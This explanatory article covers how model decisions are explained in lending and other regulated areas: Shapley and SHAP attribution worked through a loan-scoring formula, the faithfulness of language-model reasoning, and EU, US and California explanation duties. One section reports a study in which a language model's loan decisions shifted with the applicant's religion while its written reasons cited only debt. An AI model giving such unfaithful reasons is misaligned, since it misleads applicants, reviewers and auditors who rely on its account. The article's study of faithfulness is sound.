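# Explaining model decisions in regulated settings: feature attribution and written reasoning

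## What it means to explain a model's decision

An explanation of a model's decision is an account of why the model produced a particular output from a particular input. A model here is a program that turns data about a person into a score, a category or a recommendation. Lenders, insurers, employers, hospitals and public bodies use models to make decisions about people, and they often have to give reasons for those decisions afterwards. Their explanations come mainly from methods that calculate how much each piece of data contributed to the output, and from the text that language models write about their own recommendations.

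Regulators have no common definition of explainability. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial supervisors, collects several. US agencies define it as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD asks for easily understood information that lets the people affected see how an outcome came about. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, defines it as the extent to which someone can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms. A table of each input's numerical contribution could meet the US definition but not the OECD's, because the people affected might not understand it.

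### The loan example

Suppose a lender scores applications on three yes-or-no facts. D is 1 if the applicant has a high debt ratio (debts that are large relative to income), M is 1 if the applicant missed a payment in the last year, and N is 1 if the applicant's account is under a year old. Otherwise each is 0. The risk score is

f = 10 + 20D + 15M + 10DM + 5N

and the lender refuses any application that scores above 40. The term 10DM adds ten points only when a high debt ratio and a missed payment occur together. The applicant in this example has all three marks against her, so her score is 10 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 60, and the lender refuses her. Only eight different files are possible:

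| High debt ratio (D) | Missed payment (M) | New account (N) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 25 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 35 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 55 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 | refuse |

The lender refuses every applicant with both a high debt ratio and a missed payment, and no one else. A new account always adds five points to the score but never changes the decision. The applicant's new account therefore belongs in an explanation of her score, but it made no difference to her refusal. Anyone who asks for an explanation has to specify whether it should explain the score or the decision.

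In a second version of the example, the lender gives the same file to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage. The language model recommends refusal and gives written reasons, but the lender has no formula to check them against.

### One decision or the whole model

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a study of explanation duties in European law, distinguishes between global and local explanations. A global explanation covers the whole system, including how its makers built and trained it, its weaknesses, and the uses they approve. The study compares it to the leaflet that comes with a medicine. A local explanation covers one output, such as why a particular applicant did not get her loan.

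For the scoring formula, the global explanation is the formula with its cut-off of 40, and the local explanation is an account of how this applicant reached 60. People need both, because an applicant who receives only the formula must work out which terms applied to her, and an auditor who sees only the local explanation cannot tell whether the lender applied the same rule to other applicants.

Both kinds of explanation describe the model, but a reader can easily take them for descriptions of the applicant. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) separates the question of why a system denied someone credit from the question of why that person is not creditworthy. A model can predict well from facts that are correlated with default but don't cause it. The five points for a new account show how the formula uses that fact, but they aren't evidence that opening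 an account makes anyone less likely to repay.

### Interpretable models and methods applied afterwards

An interpretable model is simple enough that people can explain its output from the model itself, without a separate method. The scoring formula is an example. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, count decision trees, rule sets and linear regression as interpretable. The alternative is to choose an opaque model, such as a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, and apply an explanation method to it afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. Opaque models often predict better, though Liao and Varshney point out that interpretable ones can come close where the data are well structured and the features meaningful. Loan files often meet both conditions.

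Most post-hoc work in lending uses feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for how much it contributed to one model output. The numbers are meaningful only relative to a baseline, which is a reference applicant or group. If the baseline is an applicant with none of the three marks, who scores 10, the method has 50 points to divide among D, M and N. Forty of them are easy to assign. The other ten, from the DM term, belong to the debt ratio and the missed payment jointly, so every method needs a rule for dividing them.

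The Shapley value is such a rule. It assigns each feature its average marginal contribution to the output over all orders in which features can be added. SHAP is the family of methods and software that attributes model outputs in this way. LIME instead fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs near one case and uses that model's weights as the contributions. A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision, without assigning contributions to features. For the applicant, clearing the missed payment would bring her score down to 35 and get her the loan.

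A lender that explains an opaque model afterwards uses one system to decide and another to explain, and the second can be wrong about the first. Liao and Varshney note that most post-hoc methods only approximate the model, so they can miss unusual cases. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat even "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to verify. Their example is attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

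### How a language model comes to write its reasons

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)). The model M takes in the whole sequence so far and produces one token, which is added to the end of the sequence, and the cycle repeats. The sequence begins with the input, here the lender's instructions and the loan file. A chain of thought is the text a language model writes in this way before its answer. The model produces it because a user asks for step-by-step work or because developers have trained the model to do so. Some of that training rewards only the final answer, in which case nothing requires the chain of thought to be an accurate report of how the model reached that answer.

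The text can nevertheless shape the answer. Each cycle allows a limited amount of computation, and only the tokens carry anything new into the next one. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. That person can solve long problems, but only by writing down intermediate results. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that intermediate tokens extend what a transformer, the usual design of language model, can compute, and that the extent depends on how many tokens it writes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) finds that these tokens help with problems where each step needs the result of the previous one. In experiments on such problems, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that small transformers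 fell from perfect accuracy to chance when the experimenters erased the intermediate tokens. Weighing three facts about a borrower takes far less serial work, so these results do not establish that a loan recommendation depends on the reasoning written before it.

The text also doesn't have to record everything that shaped the answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) describes a model that first draws a reasoning text r from p(r | x), where x is the input, and then draws an answer y from p(y | x, r). Because the answer depends on x as well as r, a sentence in the loan file can affect the recommendation directly, without passing through the reasoning. Much of the computation inside each cycle also never appears in the text. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems,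 and prints 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 on its way to 42. The program needs all of those numbers, but a reader cannot tell from them what rule it applied. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call a chain of thought causal if changing it would change the answer, and point out that a causal chain can still leave out steps that mattered.

The lender may never see the chain of thought, because many products instead show the user a shortened version called a reasoning summary. The final answer usually contains reasons as well, which the following sections call an answer-text explanation. If the answer opens with "refuse" and then gives reasons, the model generated those reasons after the verdict, so they cannot have influenced it.

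### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it identifies what produced the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers must measure the two separately, because an explanation can have either quality without the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasons. A convincing explanation that misstates those reasons may be the worst outcome.

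Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Martens and colleagues describe a credit explanation that cites employment stability when the model never used it. Anyone can catch this error when the model is the scoring formula, because the formula has no term for employment, but catching it with a language model takes an experiment.

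In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used 2,500 synthetic loan applications to make pairs that differed in a chosen attribute, then had language models approve or reject each version. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, rejected one version and approved the other. It described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, and the same ratio as a concern outweighed by good creditworthiness in the approval. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason, so a loan officer reading either one alone would have seen an ordinary credit judgement.

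One such pair proves little, since a language model can give different answers to the same file by chance. Over the 2,500 applications, however, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce. The effect is small, and most applicants would have received the same decision either way. Where the decision flipped, the reasoning cited religion as a ground in only 12.4% of responses, according to another language model that checked them, so the written reasons mostly gave no sign that religion had affected the decision.

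In a cue test, researchers add a cue to the input that could influence the model's answer. If the cue changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. They also use the term "monitorability" for how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect a given property of the model's behaviour.

The way language models are trained gives reason to expect their explanations to be more plausible than faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards answers that people prefer, may work against faithful explanation. People can reward a convincing account, but they cannot see whether it matches how the model reached its decision. Testing for faithfulness is difficult for a related reason, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Sun explains that every test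 therefore relies on a stand-in with its own assumptions, and that validating those stand-ins remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and propose asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and type of case.

### The four readers

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* identifies four audiences for explanations, who differ in what they have to do next and how long they have to do it.

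The person affected must be able to contest the decision, correct wrong data, and find out what would change the result. Suppose the missed payment in the applicant's file belongs to someone else. Correcting that error gets her the loan, but proving that her account is more than a year old leaves her score at 55, and she is still refused. An explanation that listed all three marks as equal grounds could lead her to dispute the wrong one. In practice, she often receives a reason code, a standard phrase that is derived from attribution scores and states one ground for the decision. In the United States, it typically reaches her in an adverse action notice, which the law requires when a lender refuses credit or worsens its terms. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the decision.

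The human reviewer, here a loan officer, sees the output before it takes effect and must decide, usually quickly, whether to follow it. The officer needs to know that the refusal is based on the debt ratio and the missed payment together, because they can then look into the missed payment, which may have been caused by a bank error that the score cannot reflect. The danger is that the officer will accept the model's output when it is wrong, which is called overreliance, and a fluent explanation can make this worse.

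An auditor or supervisor usually works after decisions are made, with more time and with many decisions to compare. They must be able to establish whether the system behaved lawfully and consistently, and whether the reasons given to applicants match what the model did. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that auditors and supervisors will need fuller technical information than policyholders. An auditor of the language model also needs to be able to rerun it on altered files, since no single file would have revealed the effect of religion.

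Developers use explanations to find faults, preferably before the model is used on loan applicants. A developer looking at the scoring formula would ask whether the extra ten points for debt and a missed payment together reflect a real pattern in repayment or an accident of the data. Explanation methods developed around this kind of work, and Liao and Varshney warn that it is often unclear whether they suit other readers. Martens and colleagues' examples of bad explanations include a SHAP output given to a lay applicant as the reason for refusing credit.

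## Finding out what the law requires an explanation to say

Laws that require explanations of automated decisions set different standards for them. Under European data protection law, the explanation must let the person affected understand the decision well enough to contest it. US credit law requires a lender to give specific, accurate reasons for a refusal. Other rules require that professionals, such as loan officers and doctors, be able to interpret or check a system's output before they act on it.

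### The right to contest an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers automated decisions in Articles 15 and 22. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where organisations rely on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires them to let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

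Article 22 does not mention explanations, but Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and envisaged consequences. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this included a right to an explanation of an individual decision, because only the preamble mentions one. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that the right exists.

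The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

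The duty fell on the agency, although the operator had made the final decision. The Court of Justice had held in *SCHUFA Holding* (December 2023) that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision when another company draws strongly on it. A lender and a scoring company therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by dividing the work between them.

In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had infringed Article 15(1)(h). The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged this before Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert added a list of scores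 that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much EU law required.

The Court of Justice started with the word "meaningful". Some language versions of the GDPR use a word closer to "useful" or "relevant", others use one closer to "important", and the English and German words can also mean "intelligible". The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It interpreted "logic involved" as all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which an organisation uses personal data to reach a result. It then reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it, so the information has to make those reasons clear. It therefore concluded that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure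 and principles actually applied" to reach the specific result.

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. If the agency had profiled CK differently from the equal weighting it described, it had to explain how it actually reached its result. A lender that uses a language model may struggle to meet this requirement, because the model's written reasons may not be faithful.

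An accurate explanation can also fail if it is too hard to follow. The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies Article 15(1)(h), because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It cited guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which advise organisations to find simple ways to explain the rationale or criteria for a decision and do not require them to disclose the full algorithm. Even if its model is complicated, an organisation must still enable the person to understand which of her data it used.

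The Court said that for profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have led to a different result. The lender could tell its applicant that it would have approved her without the missed payment or without the high debt ratio, but that an older account alone would not have helped. An attribution list would show that the new account added to her score, but not that changing it alone would not have changed the decision.

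The Court left the final assessment to the Vienna court and limited its suggestion to profiling of this kind, so a lender should not treat it as a guarantee for every system. The applicant also has a separate, general right under Article 15(1) to see her own data, whatever the lender says about its logic. She can use it to find out if the missed payment in her file belongs to someone else.

The Court ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot fix the result of this weighing in advance, so the Court found an Austrian provision that normally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret incompatible with the GDPR. A lender that wants to keep its formula from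 applicants must therefore still be able to produce it for a regulator.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Article 22 has not changed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, but this part of the package was still not law by late November 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a 24 November update from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

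The Commission's proposal would change the test for when a company may automate a decision because a contract makes it necessary. In Vorniceanu's article *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) argues that the change would weaken this test, because a company might be able to justify automation by how it had designed its service, without showing that the service really needed it.

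The member states may have dropped this change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council draft appeared to remove it. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* summarises the October position without mentioning Article 22, which is consistent with the removal but does not confirm it. Parliament could still take a different view.

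The package could also affect Article 15, since the Council supports simpler handling of "unfounded or excessive" requests for access to data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports on a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which applied the proposed amendments to past cases. In one, Uber drivers had used their access rights to seek information about how the company's systems affected their work. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber, and the ride-hailing company Ola in a similar case, to disclose meaningful information about certain automated decisions. The study argues that the amendments could let an employer resist such a request by claiming that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. This is a trade union body's prediction about a text that may still change, but people do need access to information before they can use it to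 contest a decision.

### Article 86 of the AI Act and when it applies

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as a system for assessing people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

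Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, points out that the lender owes this explanation, not the company that built the model. The builder only has to supply the information the lender needs to prepare it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover a loan officer who reads the model's score and then refuses the application. Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover that case. The lender would have to explain how the officer used the score, which feature attribution cannot show because it describes only the model. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the person the same right, so the GDPR remains the main source of the right to an explanation for fully automated refusals.

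Going by the wording of the Act, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, though the date is less clear than most summaries suggest. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives that as the date on which the Act became generally applicable. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but only those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the new regulation did not amend it.

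Two other provisions make it uncertain how much this means for an applicant today. First, Article 86 concerns "high-risk" systems, but the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, does not apply until 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and needs no further rule. The amended text does not expressly resolve this.

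The second provision, Article 111(2), concerns systems already on the market or in service before the rules in Chapter III begin to apply. The Act applies to the companies that supply or use these systems only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this limit covers Article 86 too, so a lender that keeps an older scoring system unchanged might owe no explanation under that article even in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design is unchanged. Lenders cannot safely assume that the Omnibus postponed Article 86, but applicants may struggle to enforce it for some time. Where the decision was fully automated, a request under the GDPR is the safer route.

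### California's access right

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which the state's privacy agency issued under the California Consumer Privacy Act, also give people a right to information about decisions that affect them. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as employment, housing, education, healthcare and lending. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

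On request, a business must explain in plain language why it used the technology, how the technology processed the person's information to produce an output about her, and how the business used that output to make its decision. The explanation of how the technology processed the information may include the parameters that generated the output. Businesses do not have to disclose trade secrets. Unlike the Court of Justice, the rules do not require businesses to submit disputes over secrecy to a regulator or court.

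Human review takes a decision outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The privacy act also excludes personal data that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, already covers. That exclusion applies to much of what a bank collects from loan applicants, so the access right is likely to matter more to job applicants and tenants than to borrowers.

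### Specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit

For US borrowers, the main law on explanations is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles people to reasons when a lender refuses them credit or worsens the terms of their credit. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a formula or a language model made the decision. A lender can give the reasons with its refusal or tell the applicant that she has the right to request them.

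Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets the standard for those reasons. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) quotes the main wording. The statement must be "specific" and indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the action, and the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Regulation B also rules out telling an applicant only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender in the loan example could not just write that she scored 60 and the cut-off is 40. It would have to give reasons such as her high debt ratio and her missed payment.

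This duty is narrower than the European one, since the lender does not have to describe its procedure or say what would have changed the result. But both require the explanation to match what happened. Regulation B uses the phrase "actually considered", and the Court of Justice uses "actually applied". In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, a language model's decisions shifted with the applicant's religion, while the model gave debt as its reason. If religion changed the outcome of a real application, a notice that gave only debt as the reason would be inaccurate, and the refusal would be unlawful discrimination.

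The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, has published two circulars on how the duty applies to complex models. CU Times (May 2022) reported that the first, Circular 2022-03, warned that lenders cannot comply if their technology does not give them the specific reasons for a refusal. A footnote adds that lenders using post-hoc explanation methods must be able to validate the accuracy of these approximations, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

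The sample forms in Regulation B offer a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that lenders may not rely on the checklist when its reasons do not accurately or specifically identify the grounds for the decision. An accompanying CFPB press release noted that models often draw on large datasets, so people may be refused credit for reasons they would not think relevant to their finances. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023), a law firm's analysis, gives an example from the circular. If a lender lowered the limit on someone's credit line or closed it because of data about her spending, "purchasing history" would be too vague a reason. The notice would need details such as the type of establishment, its location or the kind of goods she bought.

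The current status of the circulars is uncertain. The CFPB now labels its page for Circular 2023-03 "Content has been archived", but does not state there that it withdrew or replaced the circular. The label does not settle the status of Circular 2022-03 either. Lenders can still use both as detailed readings of the law, but should not present them as current policy without checking. The duty to give specific, accurate principal reasons does not depend on the circulars, which are policy statements for the authorities that enforce consumer finance law. It comes from the Act, Regulation B and its official commentary. The commentary also describes ways to select the principal reasons from a credit score, which matters when a lender derives them from attribution scores.

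### Output that a professional can interpret or check

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act concern the people who work with a high-risk system. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to make it "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The lender in the example would need these instructions before it could explain another company's model to anyone else.

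Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse it when necessary. A loan officer who finds that a missed payment was a bank error therefore needs both an explanation of the score and the power to approve the loan. Experiments can test whether reviewers catch such errors.

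The Omnibus postponed both of these articles of the AI Act, but not Article 86. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators said they postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The technical documentation that Annex IV requires serves regulators more than users.

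In US law, explanation helps determine whether medical software is regulated as a medical device at all. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that the software must enable a health professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. A developer whose product fails this test may still sell it, but has to meet the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) requirements for devices.

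The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. The agency recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how its algorithm works and how they validated it. A doctor reviewing a recommendation needs this background as well as the relevant facts about the patient. If a list showed that age and blood pressure contributed most to a recommendation, the doctor would still have to judge whether those facts justify the treatment.

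### Whether an attribution list is enough

None of these laws mentions SHAP or LIME, and none treats a particular attribution method as sufficient. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest, referring generally to the "interpretation tools and methods available" to the people overseeing a system. Lenders and other organisations can therefore choose their method, but they remain responsible for making the explanation accurate and usable by its reader.

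| Duty | Reader | Required content | Could an attribution list alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), for decisions under Article 22 | Person affected | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in an intelligible form | Unlikely: the scores do not describe the procedure or show what would have changed the result |
| AI Act Article 86 | Person affected | The system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision | No: the scores describe the model, not how the organisation used it |
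| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Person affected | The purpose, the logic applied to her information, and how the business used the output | No: it could cover part of the logic only |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Credit applicant | The specific principal reasons, accurately stated | Not as raw scores, though a lender can derive the reasons from them if they are accurate |
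| AI Act Article 13 | Organisation using the system | Instructions and enough transparency to interpret the output | No: the organisation also needs the system's accuracy and limitations |
| AI Act Article 14 | Person overseeing the system | The means to interpret, disregard and reverse the output | No: it can help with interpretation only |
| FDA criterion for clinical decision software | Health professional | The basis for the recommendation, in a form she can review independently | Unlikely: she also needs the clinical grounds and the evidence of validation |

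## Computing Shapley values for one decision

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way for a group of players to divide what they earn together. When the value is applied to a model, the features take the place of the players and the model's output takes the place of the earnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) combined several earlier ways of doing this into one framework, called SHAP. The arithmetic is easy for a small model. Deciding what the output would be without a given feature is harder, and the answer can change the main reason given for a refusal.

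### The formula

The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of features and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The value function v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. The second bracket is therefore the marginal contribution of i, the change in the output when i joins the features in S. The first bracket is a weight. Since n features can join in n! different orders, and |S| is the number of features in S, the weight equals the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

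The lender's scoring formula needs all three facts about an applicant, so it has no output for a partial file. One solution is to take the missing facts from a baseline applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this Baseline Shapley. If the baseline applicant has none of the three marks, v(S) is the score of someone with only the marks in S, and the eight files in the earlier table supply every value the formula needs. The three marks can join in six orders:

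| Order | Debt ratio (D) adds | Missed payment (M) adds | New account (N) adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, N | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| D, N, M | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| M, D, N | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| M, N, D | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| N, D, M | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| N, M, D | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 25 | 20 | 5 |

The debt ratio adds 20 points if it is added before the missed payment and 30 if it is added after, because the extra ten points apply only when both are present. The three averages sum to the 50 points between the baseline and the applicant's score. The formula gives the same answer. For D, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for {M}, 1/6 for {N} and 1/3 for {M, N}, so its Shapley value is 20/3 + 30/6 + 20/6 + 30/3 = 25.

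### The properties that single it out

The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties, as *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) notes:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the output minus the baseline output.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set receive the same contribution.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
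- Additivity: the contributions for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the contributions for each.

These properties solve the loan example without listing any orders. Additivity lets the lender divide the points from each term of the scoring formula separately. Dummy and efficiency assign the 20 points from 20D to the debt ratio, the 15 from 15M to the missed payment and the 5 from 5N to the new account. Symmetry splits the 10 points from 10DM equally between the debt ratio and the missed payment, which brings the totals to 25, 20 and 5. Any value function is a sum of such terms, each of which takes effect only when a particular set of features is present, so no other rule can satisfy all four properties.

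Without the symmetry requirement, a lender could always add the marks in the order D, M, N and report 20, 25 and 5. Those numbers also sum to 50, but the missed payment gets all ten of the joint points. Lundberg and Lee used a different list of properties and claimed that symmetry followed from the others. Sundararajan and Najmi disproved this with a similar fixed-order rule. The mistake affects the proof but not SHAP's numbers, because SHAP averages over all orders.

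Additivity is harder to justify. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites game theorists who call it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other properties. The paper gives the example of a model that multiplies together independent features that each average zero. Every feature receives an equal share of the output, even if one value is far larger than the rest. The equal split of the applicant's joint ten points raises the same issue on a small scale.

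### How the baseline changes the main reason

Suppose the lender compares the same applicant with someone who has a high debt ratio but no missed payment and no new account. This baseline applicant scores 30. The debt ratio is now the same in both files, so it contributes nothing. The missed payment adds 25 points in every order and the new account adds 5, for a total of 30. Changing the baseline has made the missed payment the largest contribution instead of the debt ratio, although the model and the applicant are the same.

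Both lists are correct. The first explains why she scored 60 and not 10, and the second why she scored 60 and not 30. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as an advantage in lending. A refused applicant may get more use from an explanation that covers only what she can change, and the lender can produce one by giving the baseline applicant her fixed characteristics. A baseline with a high debt ratio would suit someone who cannot reduce her debts soon, but it would also hide that a lower debt ratio alone would have got her the loan.

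A lender can also use a group as the baseline and average the contributions over its members. If half the group has no marks and half has only a high debt ratio, the contributions are 12.5 for the debt ratio, 22.5 for the missed payment and 5 for the new account. They sum to 40, the applicant's 60 minus the group's average score of 20. But no file in the example scores 20. Kumar and colleagues point out that an average may match no real case, which makes it odd to explain to an applicant why they scored 60 rather than 20.

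### What it means to remove a feature

A fixed baseline replaces each removed feature with one chosen value. Marginal sampling replaces it with values from many people in a background group, regardless of the applicant's remaining features, and averages the model's outputs. Conditional sampling also averages, but only over people who match the applicant on the remaining features. Researchers often call marginal sampling "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional sampling "observational" or "on-manifold".

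*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a model that has two yes-or-no inputs but uses only one, f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and each is 1 for half the population. The applicant has 1 for both.

| Gap filled by | Neither known | Only x1 known | Only x2 known | Both known | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
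|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal sampling | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The results differ because of the column where only x2 is known. Under marginal sampling, x2 gives no information about x1, so the average output stays at 0.5. Under conditional sampling, everyone who matches the applicant on x2 also has x1 = 1, so the average rises to 1. x2 therefore receives the whole gain of 0.5 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second.

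Marginal sampling has two versions. A lender can copy all the missing values from the same person, which preserves the relationships among them, or draw each value from a different person. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example where the model multiplies two inputs that are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The average output is 0.5 if both values come from one person and 0.25 if they come from different people. For an applicant with an output of 1, the contributions therefore sum to 0.5 in the first version and 0.75 in the second.

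Marginal and conditional sampling give identical results if the features are independent. Features in loan data rarely are, since people with high debts are also more likely to miss payments.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal sampling. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the model. Debt may cause missed payments in a person's life, but only the entered values cause the model's output, and anyone can change one of them without changing the others. Marginal sampling calculates the effect of such a change, so it doesn't require a theory of how debt and missed payments are related. It correctly assigns zero to an input like x2, which cannot change the output.

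They also tested both approaches on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor data, and found marginal sampling more accurate. They defined the correct attribution for each feature as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal sampling gives exactly this formula for a linear model, so that definition largely determined the result.

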